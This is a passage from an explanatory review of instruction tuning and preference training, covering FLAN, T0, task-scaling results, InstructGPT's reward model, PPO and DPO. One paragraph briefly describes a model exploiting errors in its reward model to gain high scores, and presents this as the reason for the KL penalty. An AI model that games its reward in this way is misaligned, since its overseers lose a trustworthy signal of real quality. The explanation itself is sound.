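The legal position is harder to check because each dataset has its own conditions, which still apply after its entries are rewritten as instructions. One dataset may forbid commercial use while another has no clear licence, and the film reviews or news articles inside a dataset may belong to people who never agreed to its release. A company that trains on a merged collection would have to trace every part back to its origin. Legal and AI experts began tracing 44 widely used collections, containing 1,858 separate datasets, for *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023).

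Merging also makes it more likely that test questions end up in the training set. Two collections may contain the same dataset under different names, or two tasks may draw on the same text. Wang and colleagues removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 tasks for training in English. Iyer and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words or tokens, then checked by hand about 14,000 pairs in which more than 1% of the test task's examples overlapped with the training task. They kept pairs that drew on a common source such as Wikipedia but had unrelated answers.

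A test can also leak earlier, through the web pages that the base model trained on. Wei and colleagues found that two of FLAN's reading tests, DROP and SQuAD 2.0, overlapped almost completely with the base model's training text. Nearly all of the overlap was in the passages. For SQuAD 2.0, the training text contained both the question and its answer for only 5 of 11,153 test examples. Across all the tests they checked, the model did not do systematically worse on examples with no overlap. This is reassuring in general but is weak evidence for DROP and SQuAD 2.0, which had only 61 and 106 such examples.

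Once a dataset is used for training, it can no longer test how a model performs on unseen tasks. Webson and colleagues excluded the datasets OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3 from T0's training to compare the two models fairly. They trained a second version that included those datasets, and a third that also included most of SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. This left only natural language inference and BIG-bench, a newer benchmark, as held-out tasks for the third version. Longpre and colleagues, whose mixture included most of the earlier collections, used MMLU and a harder selection from BIG-bench to measure performance on unseen tasks.

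## Does adding tasks help with tasks the model has not seen?

FLAN's training mixture helped it with tasks it had never seen. When Wei and colleagues tested it on held-out clusters without worked examples, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the best template for each. The gains depended on the kind of test. In seven commonsense and pronoun tests, a model only has to finish a sentence, which a base model already does, and FLAN beat its own base model on just three of them. Instructions can even lower scores on such tests: when Webson and colleagues removed the instruction from one of them, T0's median score rose from 34% to 58%.

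### What FLAN's gains depended on

In one of three experiments on where the gains came from, Wei and colleagues held out natural language inference, trivia questions and commonsense reasoning, then trained on one to seven of the other task clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment, which added almost nothing, and had not levelled off at seven. Because the researchers always added the clusters with the most datasets first, the experiment can't show which cluster helped most, or separate the effect of a new kind of task from the effect of more datasets.

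A second experiment varied the size of the model, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning clearly helped the two largest models (68 and 137 billion), but it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

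The third experiment removed the instructions from training, because training on many tasks might help even without them. One model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." Another was trained with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters. The comparison is a little unfair to the first model, because its test included instructions and its training did not. But the second model still fell well short of FLAN when it was tested with dataset names, as in its training.

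### From seven clusters to 1,836 tasks

Larger collections let researchers test the effect of adding more tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on random subsets of their 757 English training tasks and tested it on 119 unseen ones. Iyer and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. In both experiments, scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks. Iyer and colleagues also found that scores on tasks included in every training set hardly changed as more tasks were added.

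Longpre and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They trained T5 models of five sizes on subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on all 1,836 tasks in the Flan 2022 collection. Every subset included the same eight tasks, which they also used for testing. Scores on those eight peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, rose roughly log-linearly with the number of tasks, and all model sizes except the smallest did best with the full collection.

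A log-linear gain means that each doubling of the number of tasks adds the same number of points. If $T$ is the number of tasks, the score is

$$s(T) = a + b \log_2 T,$$

where $b$ is the gain from one doubling. Wang and colleagues' results give a rough value for $b$. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 training tasks and 54.3 with the full set. (The measure is ROUGE-L, which counts overlap in wording with a reference answer and runs to 100.) Going from 128 to 757 tasks is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.3 points. If the same line holds above and below that range, the value of each extra task falls quickly:

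| Number of training tasks | Tasks added | Points gained | Points per added task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 8 | 2.3 | 0.29 |
| 128 to 256 | 128 | 2.3 | 0.018 |
| 757 to 1,514 | 757 | 2.3 | 0.003 |

A gain of three thousandths of a point per added task may be worthwhile if the task comes from an existing dataset and needs only a template, but it looks poor if experts have to write the examples. At $333 per answer and twenty answers per task, the last doubling in the table would cost about $5 million.

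On the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues' best model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 62.0 on the unseen tasks, while a model of the same size trained directly on those tasks scored 74.3. If each doubling of the number of training tasks also added 2.3 points for this larger model, closing the gap would take about 31,000 tasks. No collection in 2022 was close to that size. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes 4.3 million templates, which produced about 1.08 billion instructions from web-scale text, but a template is a much smaller unit than a task, so the template count isn't directly comparable to these task counts.

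Whether the gains "flatten" is partly a matter of how one draws the graph. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls it a plausible speculation that a certain number of representative tasks is enough, and that more may bring no further gain. On a perfectly log-linear curve from 8 to 1,836 tasks, about two-thirds of the total gain has already arrived by task 300. Plotted on an ordinary scale, the rest looks almost flat. Longpre and colleagues thought the largest models could benefit from thousands more tasks, but cautioned that this would depend on the tasks' quality and diversity. (Their collection first appeared in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, by Chung, Hou and colleagues in 2022, which applied it to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.)

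Adding examples of the same tasks stops helping sooner than adding new tasks does. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, using more than 64 examples per task did not improve results on unseen tasks. *AgentBank* (2024) found a weaker version of this pattern when training models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Training on more tasks improved results on held-out ones. Going from 1,000 recorded attempts to over 50,000 also helped a great deal, but those gains were levelling off.

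### A better mixture of the same tasks

Longpre and colleagues also removed one component of Flan 2022 at a time and retrained the 3-billion-parameter model each time. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of the harder tasks in BIG-bench.

| Training mixture | Trained tasks | MMLU | MMLU with worked examples | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 |
| No reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 |
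| No balancing of sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 |
| No few-shot formats | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 |

Most of these changes barely affected scores on trained tasks, so a team that tested only on those tasks would have missed most of the benefit. Balancing the sources helped on every test. Few-shot formats mattered most when the test included worked examples, and leaving those formats out of training slightly improved one score.

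The experiments also show that the number of tasks in a collection is a poor predictor of how much it helps. When Longpre and colleagues trained the same base model on each older collection separately, Super-NaturalInstructions gave the lowest MMLU score, 35.6, despite having by far the most tasks. The original FLAN, with 62 datasets, reached 41.4, and P3 reached 46.1. They then left out one source at a time from a mixture that weighted all sources equally. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions, which contributed more than 1,500 tasks, lowered the MMLU score by only half a point, while removing the part of P3 not already in FLAN lowered it by 2.6 points.

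This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, whose test tasks had the same long definitions and layout as their training tasks. Adding tasks written in one style seems to help most with other tasks in that style.

Iyer and colleagues found that training on datasets whose answers include the reasoning raised scores on two held-out reasoning tasks from 12.2 to 31.6. Overall results were best when these datasets made up just 1% of the mixture, and several unrelated categories also improved.

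### Why small models gained this time

Instruction tuning made FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model worse on held-out tasks, but it improved T0 at 3 billion parameters in the same year, and Flan 2022 improved even smaller models. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that about 40 tasks use up a small model's capacity. T5-Base, the second smallest of Longpre and colleagues' models and far smaller than FLAN's, was still improving on MMLU at 1,836 tasks. Performance on trained tasks did decline after 200 tasks, which looks like a capacity limit, but this affected how well the models retained old skills, not whether they could handle new ones.

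Webson and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that T5 learned by filling in missing passages of text, which they consider a more effective way to train a base model than predicting the next word throughout, as FLAN's base model did. T5 also has a separate component for reading the input. The second explanation is that T0's templates are more varied.

T5's design can't be necessary, because models built more like FLAN's also improved later. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which predicts the next word, on Super-NaturalInstructions. Its accuracy on unseen classification tasks rose from 4% to 59%. LLaMA was a newer base model and the tests were different, so this result doesn't establish what went wrong with FLAN's smaller models. Nobody has repeated that experiment while changing one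 factor at a time.

Wang and colleagues found that training on more tasks could nearly make up for using a smaller model. A T5 model with about 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.4 after training on 128.

### Number, variety and wording

Adding tasks to a real mixture usually adds both new subjects and new phrasings. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton separated the two by using an artificial task in which every instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. The rule "an → ou" applies only to the first match, so it turns "banana" into "bouana". They trained small models from scratch on a million examples each, varied how many different rules those examples covered, and tested the models on new rules.

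Models trained on fewer than 300 string-rewriting rules never learned to apply a new one, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules, a threshold specific to this experiment. Results on real tasks follow smooth log-linear curves instead, perhaps because a benchmark averages over many skills, whereas rewriting strings is a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

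Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all alike. The researchers restricted the rules to strings with a pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirror images. A model trained on one kind of pattern could apply new rules of that kind, but scored zero on less restricted ones. Mixing two of the kinds did not help. Models trained on all three, with more than 500 rules, could handle strings with no pattern. Variety also made up for imbalance. When a few rules dominated the training set, performance collapsed with 1,000 rules but barely suffered with 10,000.

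The researchers acknowledge that letter strings leave out most of what makes language hard. Llama 2, a pretrained model, also improved with more instructions on a harder rewriting task. *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) then tested real data. A coding model trained on 20,000 programming examples averaged 64.2 on four coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general requests raised the average to 67.1, above the 66.4 it reached with 75,000 programming examples. Replacing 5,000 gave an average of only 64.5, so too much variety can erase most of the gain for a specialized model.

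In their tests of a general-purpose model, training on 20,000 examples, half of them reasoning problems and half from a broader collection, gave an average score of 44.9, compared with 41.7 for training on 80,000 reasoning problems alone. The mixed set's lead comes from one test of following precise instructions, on which it scored 43.9 and the reasoning problems 24.7. Without that test, the larger, narrower set scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.0. The added variety improved the model's ability to follow instructions, while training on more reasoning problems improved its performance on similar problems.

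Varied wording has an even narrower effect. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the instructions always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". One model solved 98% of puzzles of the familiar kind, but none when the instructions renamed the moves, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4. It kept answering "up" and "down", and when the researchers scored those answers by the old rules, it solved 93%. The model had learned to ignore the move names in the instructions because they never changed during training.

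Training with randomly chosen names for the moves fixed this, raising success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. But on harder puzzles, with a larger grid and two boxes, success fell from 19% to 9%. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers as well raised it to 40%. Training on varied instructions can therefore teach a model to read them, but the model still needs better demonstrations to learn a harder task.

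In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tested them with paraphrases of that instruction. In models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, training on the one wording reduced the variation in scores between paraphrases by 54 to 71%. At 8 billion parameters, where there was less variation to begin with, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

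The two findings are compatible because paraphrasing an instruction preserves its meaning, while renaming a move changes it. A model whose output depends little on its instructions will be steady across paraphrases but will also miss a real change. Steadiness alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its instructions. T0's results suggest that variety of tasks and variety of wording also have different effects. More templates per dataset usually made its scores less dependent on phrasing, while more datasets (from 39 to 49 to 55) raised its median scores without consistently making them steadier.

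### Did the models learn tasks or answer formats?

A more basic objection is that the models may have learned what an answer should look like rather than how to follow instructions, and that this was enough to score well on the tests. Kung and Peng tested this by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions with stripped-down task definitions. They kept only the list of possible labels for classification tasks and deleted the definitions for all other tasks. The model did almost as well on unseen tasks as one trained on the full definitions. Training with worked examples whose answers were wrong also made little difference, as long as there were no more than 50 training examples per task.

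Before instruction tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification questions were among the permitted labels, and 13% were correct. After training on a single example of each task, 97% were permitted labels and 43% were correct. Picking a permitted label at random gets 42.6% correct, so at that stage the model had apparently learned only to choose from the list.

This is a serious problem for any comparison of instruction-tuned and base models that scores free-form answers. LLaMA's jump from 4% to 59% must be partly due to this effect, since 4% is far worse than guessing. The effect can also make an instruction-tuned model look worse than it is. T0 scored 34% on Super-NaturalInstructions' classification tasks, below random guessing, because over a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose from the permitted labels, it scored 51%.

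That last figure is also part of the reply, because it is well above what guessing would give. Webson and colleagues had already avoided the problem in their own tests of T0. Where a question had fixed options, they took the option the model gave the highest probability, so even a base model could not lose marks for a badly formed answer. T0 still beat its base model on every held-out dataset, so its gains there must have come from choosing the right option more often.

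The models in Kung and Peng's experiment may have learned more than the headline result suggests. With 200 training examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, and models trained on correct worked examples began to outperform those trained on wrong ones. The requests without definitions also kept two worked examples, from which a model could often infer the task. Wang and colleagues measured how much a definition adds to two such examples, using their 3-billion-parameter model. With only a short name for the task, the model scored 21.2. It scored 45.0 with a definition alone and 49.3 with two examples alone. With both it scored 54.3, so the definition partly repeated what the examples showed but still added five points.

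Format learning is also a poor explanation for the scaling curves. If one example per task is enough to get 97% of answers into the right format, gains from learning the format should stop early, yet MMLU scores kept rising up to 1,836 tasks. Some of the rise could still be format learning, since more tasks bring more formats, but MMLU uses the same multiple-choice format throughout.

The objection fits well with the "unlocking" view of instruction tuning. Hewitt (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that a base model began to follow instructions after training on answers alone, without the requests. A model trained only on a narrow kind of request, such as poetry, would also write a recipe when asked. It takes very little to make a base model start answering. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much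 of the later training is superficial in this sense, and found that a large share was, especially for safety, but not all of it.

How much a model relies on the instruction may also depend on its training data. Kung and Peng repeated their test with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 varied, machine-written instructions with no division into tasks. They gave it the unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions without further training. Stripping the definitions from these requests lowered its accuracy on classification only slightly, from 45% to 42%, but lowered its score on tasks that required a written answer from 44.4 to 34.8. In classification, a model can get most of what it needs to know about the task from the list of labels, but Alpaca was using the instruction on the written tasks, which have no such list.

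## How does preference feedback train a model without a list of tasks?

Most requests to an assistant are like the written tasks on which Alpaca relied on its instructions: they come with no list of permitted answers, and many different answers would do. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, learned to handle such requests largely from people's rankings of its answers. Its training had three stages, each with its own set of requests:

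| Stage | Training requests | From contractors | From customers | What people added to each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a full answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The last row matters most to the argument that nobody needs a full list of tasks, because people supplied only the requests for that stage.

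### Where the requests came from

About 40 contractors wrote the first requests, which were of three kinds. For some, a contractor made up a task, aiming to keep the tasks varied. For others, a contractor wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, which the researchers could recombine into several training examples. This is partly why contractors account for so much of the first row. The remaining requests were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. One contractor reduced the applications to vague descriptions to keep the applicants anonymous, and others wrote requests to match. The project therefore did start with something like a list of tasks, which came from the applicants.

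OpenAI released an early model trained on these demonstrations in January 2021. Customers tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their later requests from there. They dropped near-duplicates, removed personal information and kept at most about 200 requests per customer. This limit keeps a few heavy users from dominating the data, much as FLAN's cap does for large datasets. The reinforcement learning set averages six requests per customer, so it covers roughly 5,000 customers.

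The contractors judged every answer by one general standard, whereas a list of tasks normally comes with a definition of a good answer to each one. They worked out what the user probably wanted, then judged how helpful, truthful and harmless each answer was. They prioritized helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Under the evaluation guidelines, they settled borderline cases by choosing the answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". Such a broad standard leaves room for disagreement, and pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

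### Turning rankings into scores

Showing someone several answers at once saves labour, because the person reads the request only once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave this reason for asking people to choose among four answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a full ranking, which contains more information. A ranking of $K$ answers settles every pair among them, which makes

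$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties, which the researchers discarded.

The reward model learns from these comparisons. To build it, the researchers took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. The model reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r_\theta(x, y)$. Training lowers the loss

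$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \, E\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer in the pair, and $E$ is an average over the comparisons. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. The fraction in front keeps a request with nine ranked answers from counting six times as much as a request with four.

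Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 to the clumsy but accurate summary of the suitcase complaint and −0.5 to the smooth one with the invented promise. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person would pick the clumsy summary 73% of the time, and its loss on this comparison is 0.31. Other differences give:

| Preferred score minus other score | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
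| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 100.5 and 99.5 would give the same loss. To fix the scale, the researchers shifted all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on this method, compares such scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

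The comparisons from a ranking of nine answers overlap heavily, since each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Training on all the comparisons for a request in one step prevented the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

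The formula has no term for the task. The request is part of the input, so rankings of rap lyrics and of complaint summaries adjust the same parameters. Earlier projects used much more data for a single task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The category shares that Ouyang and colleagues report for InstructGPT imply that only about 1,100 of the customer requests used for its reward model asked for a summary. Pooling requests this way can work only if the qualities that make a summary good, such as not inventing facts, are also useful for judging other answers.

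Existing datasets did play a small part. The reward model started from a copy of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including DROP and MultiNLI. The researchers said this was mostly for historical reasons, and they got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3.

### Training on requests without labels

In the reinforcement learning stage, a program picks a customer's request at random, the language model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues repeated this 256,000 times, or about eight times per request.

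The model wrote all 256,000 answers during training, so no person had rated any of them. At the $1.30 per judgement mentioned earlier, paying people to judge them all would have cost about $330,000. Training would also have been very slow, because the researchers updated the model after every 512 answers and would have had to pause 500 times while people judged them. With a reward model, adding requests like the 31,144 unlabelled ones takes only computing time, so the range of requests in training can grow with use without more human labelling.

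They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The requests came from the same service as the ranked ones and fell into similar categories, so most were probably new examples of familiar kinds of request.

Training raises the value of the following objective:

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, E_{z}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(z)\right].$$

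$\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the SFT model assigned to it before reinforcement learning began. $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the second and third terms.

The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for drifting away from the SFT model. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, which is fairly lenient. If the model makes every token of a 100-token answer about 1.65 times as likely as the SFT model did, the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's two probabilities is about 50, and the penalty is about one point. The drift still increases the total reward if it raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure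 of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer for everything, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people who did the ranking, so a language model trained hard enough against it may find answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF for this reason.

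The $\gamma$ term adds more training on GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pieces of this text for every answer the model wrote. They added the term to reduce the alignment tax, after early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests.

All this used little computing compared with training GPT-3. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done in a day by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ calculations a second. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the figures were:

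| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's original training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the added pretraining term | 60 | 1.6% |

Reinforcement learning still used twelve times as much compute as SFT. It is also harder to run, because the model has to write new answers throughout training, and the program has to keep three other models in memory: the reward model, the original SFT model, and a "value" model that PPO uses to estimate the score an answer is likely to get.

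### Removing the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective, leaving out the pretraining term. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

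The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose only two summaries of the suitcase complaint were possible. The SFT model gives the smooth one a probability of 0.8 and the clumsy one 0.2, their rewards are −0.5 and 0.5 as before, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Multiplying 0.8 by $e^{-1}$ gives 0.29, and multiplying 0.2 by $e^{1}$ gives 0.54. After dividing each by their total, 0.84, we find that the best model under this objective would write the smooth summary with probability 0.35 and the clumsy one with probability 0.65.

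Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for real requests, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting what is left into the loss gives

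$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -E\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. Each model can compute its probability directly. In the example, the clumsy summary's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.65 and the smooth one's falls from 0.8 to 0.35. Multiplying the logarithms of the two ratios by 0.5 gives 0.59 and −0.41, a difference of 1, which is the original reward difference. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If 73% of people prefer the clumsy summary, the average loss is lowest when the difference is 1.

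DPO raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, adjusting more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This weighting seems to matter, because a simpler version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

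DPO's simplicity limits which requests it can train on. It learns only from labelled pairs, while a reward model can score an answer to any request, as *GIFT* (2025) points out. Plain DPO could not use the 31,144 unlabelled requests in InstructGPT's data. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that DPO leaves out the extra requests PPO can use, although DPO still beat PPO when they tested both on news articles. They suggest that a DPO-trained model might label new requests itself, since its probabilities imply a reward for any answer.

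That implied reward may be less reliable than a separate reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same comparisons, using the same loss and the same six language models. The implied rewards were generally less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but comparable or better on mathematics and code. As with SFT, raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of another with the same meaning.

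### The argument against listing tasks

The case for doing without a full list of tasks can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Requests:** real use supplies the requests.
2. **Judging:** judging answers is easier than writing them.
3. **Scoring:** a reward model can score answers that no one has rated.
4. **Extension:** the trained model extends the behaviour to new kinds of request.
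5. **Conclusion:** therefore developers can train a model to follow instructions without listing every task and writing examples for it.

Each premise removes part of the cost of writing examples by hand, which was $C = T(f + np/u)$. If users supply the requests, nobody has to think up and define each task, so most of the fixed cost $f$ disappears. If judging is easier than writing, the price $p$ of a label falls. A reward model reduces $n$, the number of labels people must provide. If the model can extend what it learns to new requests, $T$, the number of tasks in training, can be much smaller than the number of tasks people will eventually want.

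Users sent far more varied requests than the makers of FLAN had datasets for. Ouyang and colleagues think this variety is one reason why contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 data. But a sample of user requests can miss things. The waiting list that supplied most of these users began with OpenAI's own employees, and over 96% of the data was in English. A task that few of these users needed would get very little training. Users may also not bother to ask for things the current model does badly. Developers now don't rely on user requests alone. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, writing requests is one of the main jobs they still pay people to do, because the requests determine which topics the model trains on.

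In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that judging behaviour is easier than producing it for many tasks, though not necessarily all. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. They could recognise a backflip, though none of them could have demonstrated it in the robot's body.

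Leike and colleagues also describe an exception. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is no easier than writing it, because both require knowing the right answer. If the user also wants an explanation, checking the response is usually easier than writing it. Comparisons would therefore save little work on FLAN's many short-answer datasets, and save the most on the open-ended writing that OpenAI's customers often wanted.

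The premise about scoring comes from the same early work, in which Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment because a learned reward supplied the rest. InstructGPT applies the idea to language. A game or a simulated robot has one goal, but InstructGPT's reward model has to score responses to requests ranging from rap lyrics to missing citations. Its scores on an unusual request are only as reliable as that request is similar to the ones in the ranked data.

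The most important premise is that training extends to new requests. Without it, the other three premises would make training cheaper per task, but somebody would still have to make sure that every task was covered. Ouyang and colleagues call generalisation important because supervising a model on every task would be "prohibitively expensive". Their evidence at the time was examples of InstructGPT answering questions about code and following instructions in other languages, both of which were rare in its training, but they did not measure this systematically. Instruction mixtures such as FLAN depend on the same premise because they also leave out most tasks.

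### Why demonstrations still come first

Preference feedback still needs demonstrations. If contractors had ranked GPT-3's answers to the request for a story about a frog, they might have had to choose between several lists of story assignments. A comparison is useful only if at least one of the answers is a reasonable attempt, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. Ouyang and colleagues therefore started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on two passes through the demonstrations, with some of GPT-3's original training data mixed in. In 2026, Lambert still described training a model to follow users' questions as the first step of RLHF.

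Comparisons also go out of date in a way that demonstrations do not. Lambert says they work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models make different mistakes. As the model improves, a team may need people to judge its newer answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from SFT models, and some used answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

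DPO needs a similar starting point. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a dialogue model on public comparisons, no SFT model was available, so they first fine-tuned a base model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair.

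## Which approach won when the two were compared directly?

Preference feedback won clearly on requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on FLAN's data and another on T0's, then had contractors compare both models' answers with InstructGPT's. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each plus or minus 4 points. However, InstructGPT had also trained on more realistic requests, similar to those in the test, which makes the result weaker evidence for preference feedback itself.

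### The 2022 experiment

All three models started from the same GPT-3, so the result can't come from differences in size or pretraining. The researchers cut T0's data from 96 million examples to about a million to bring it close to FLAN's 1.2 million. They tried two training settings for each dataset, used InstructGPT's reward model to score the answers at different points in training, and kept the best version of each model, which in both cases had been trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's scores had levelled off after about 400,000, so more training on the same data would probably not have helped. This selection method favoured the FLAN and T0 models, since the reward model predicts what the contractors like.

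GPT-3 fine-tuned on either the FLAN or T0 mixture got better ratings than plain GPT-3, and about the same ratings as GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions. (Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt.) InstructGPT did better still. Contractors preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

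Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations for the mixtures' poor results. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Matching the variety of real users' inputs with public datasets is also hard. Both explanations are about the requests, and both could be true even if training on comparisons worked no better than training on demonstrations.

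### How much of the gain came from comparisons?

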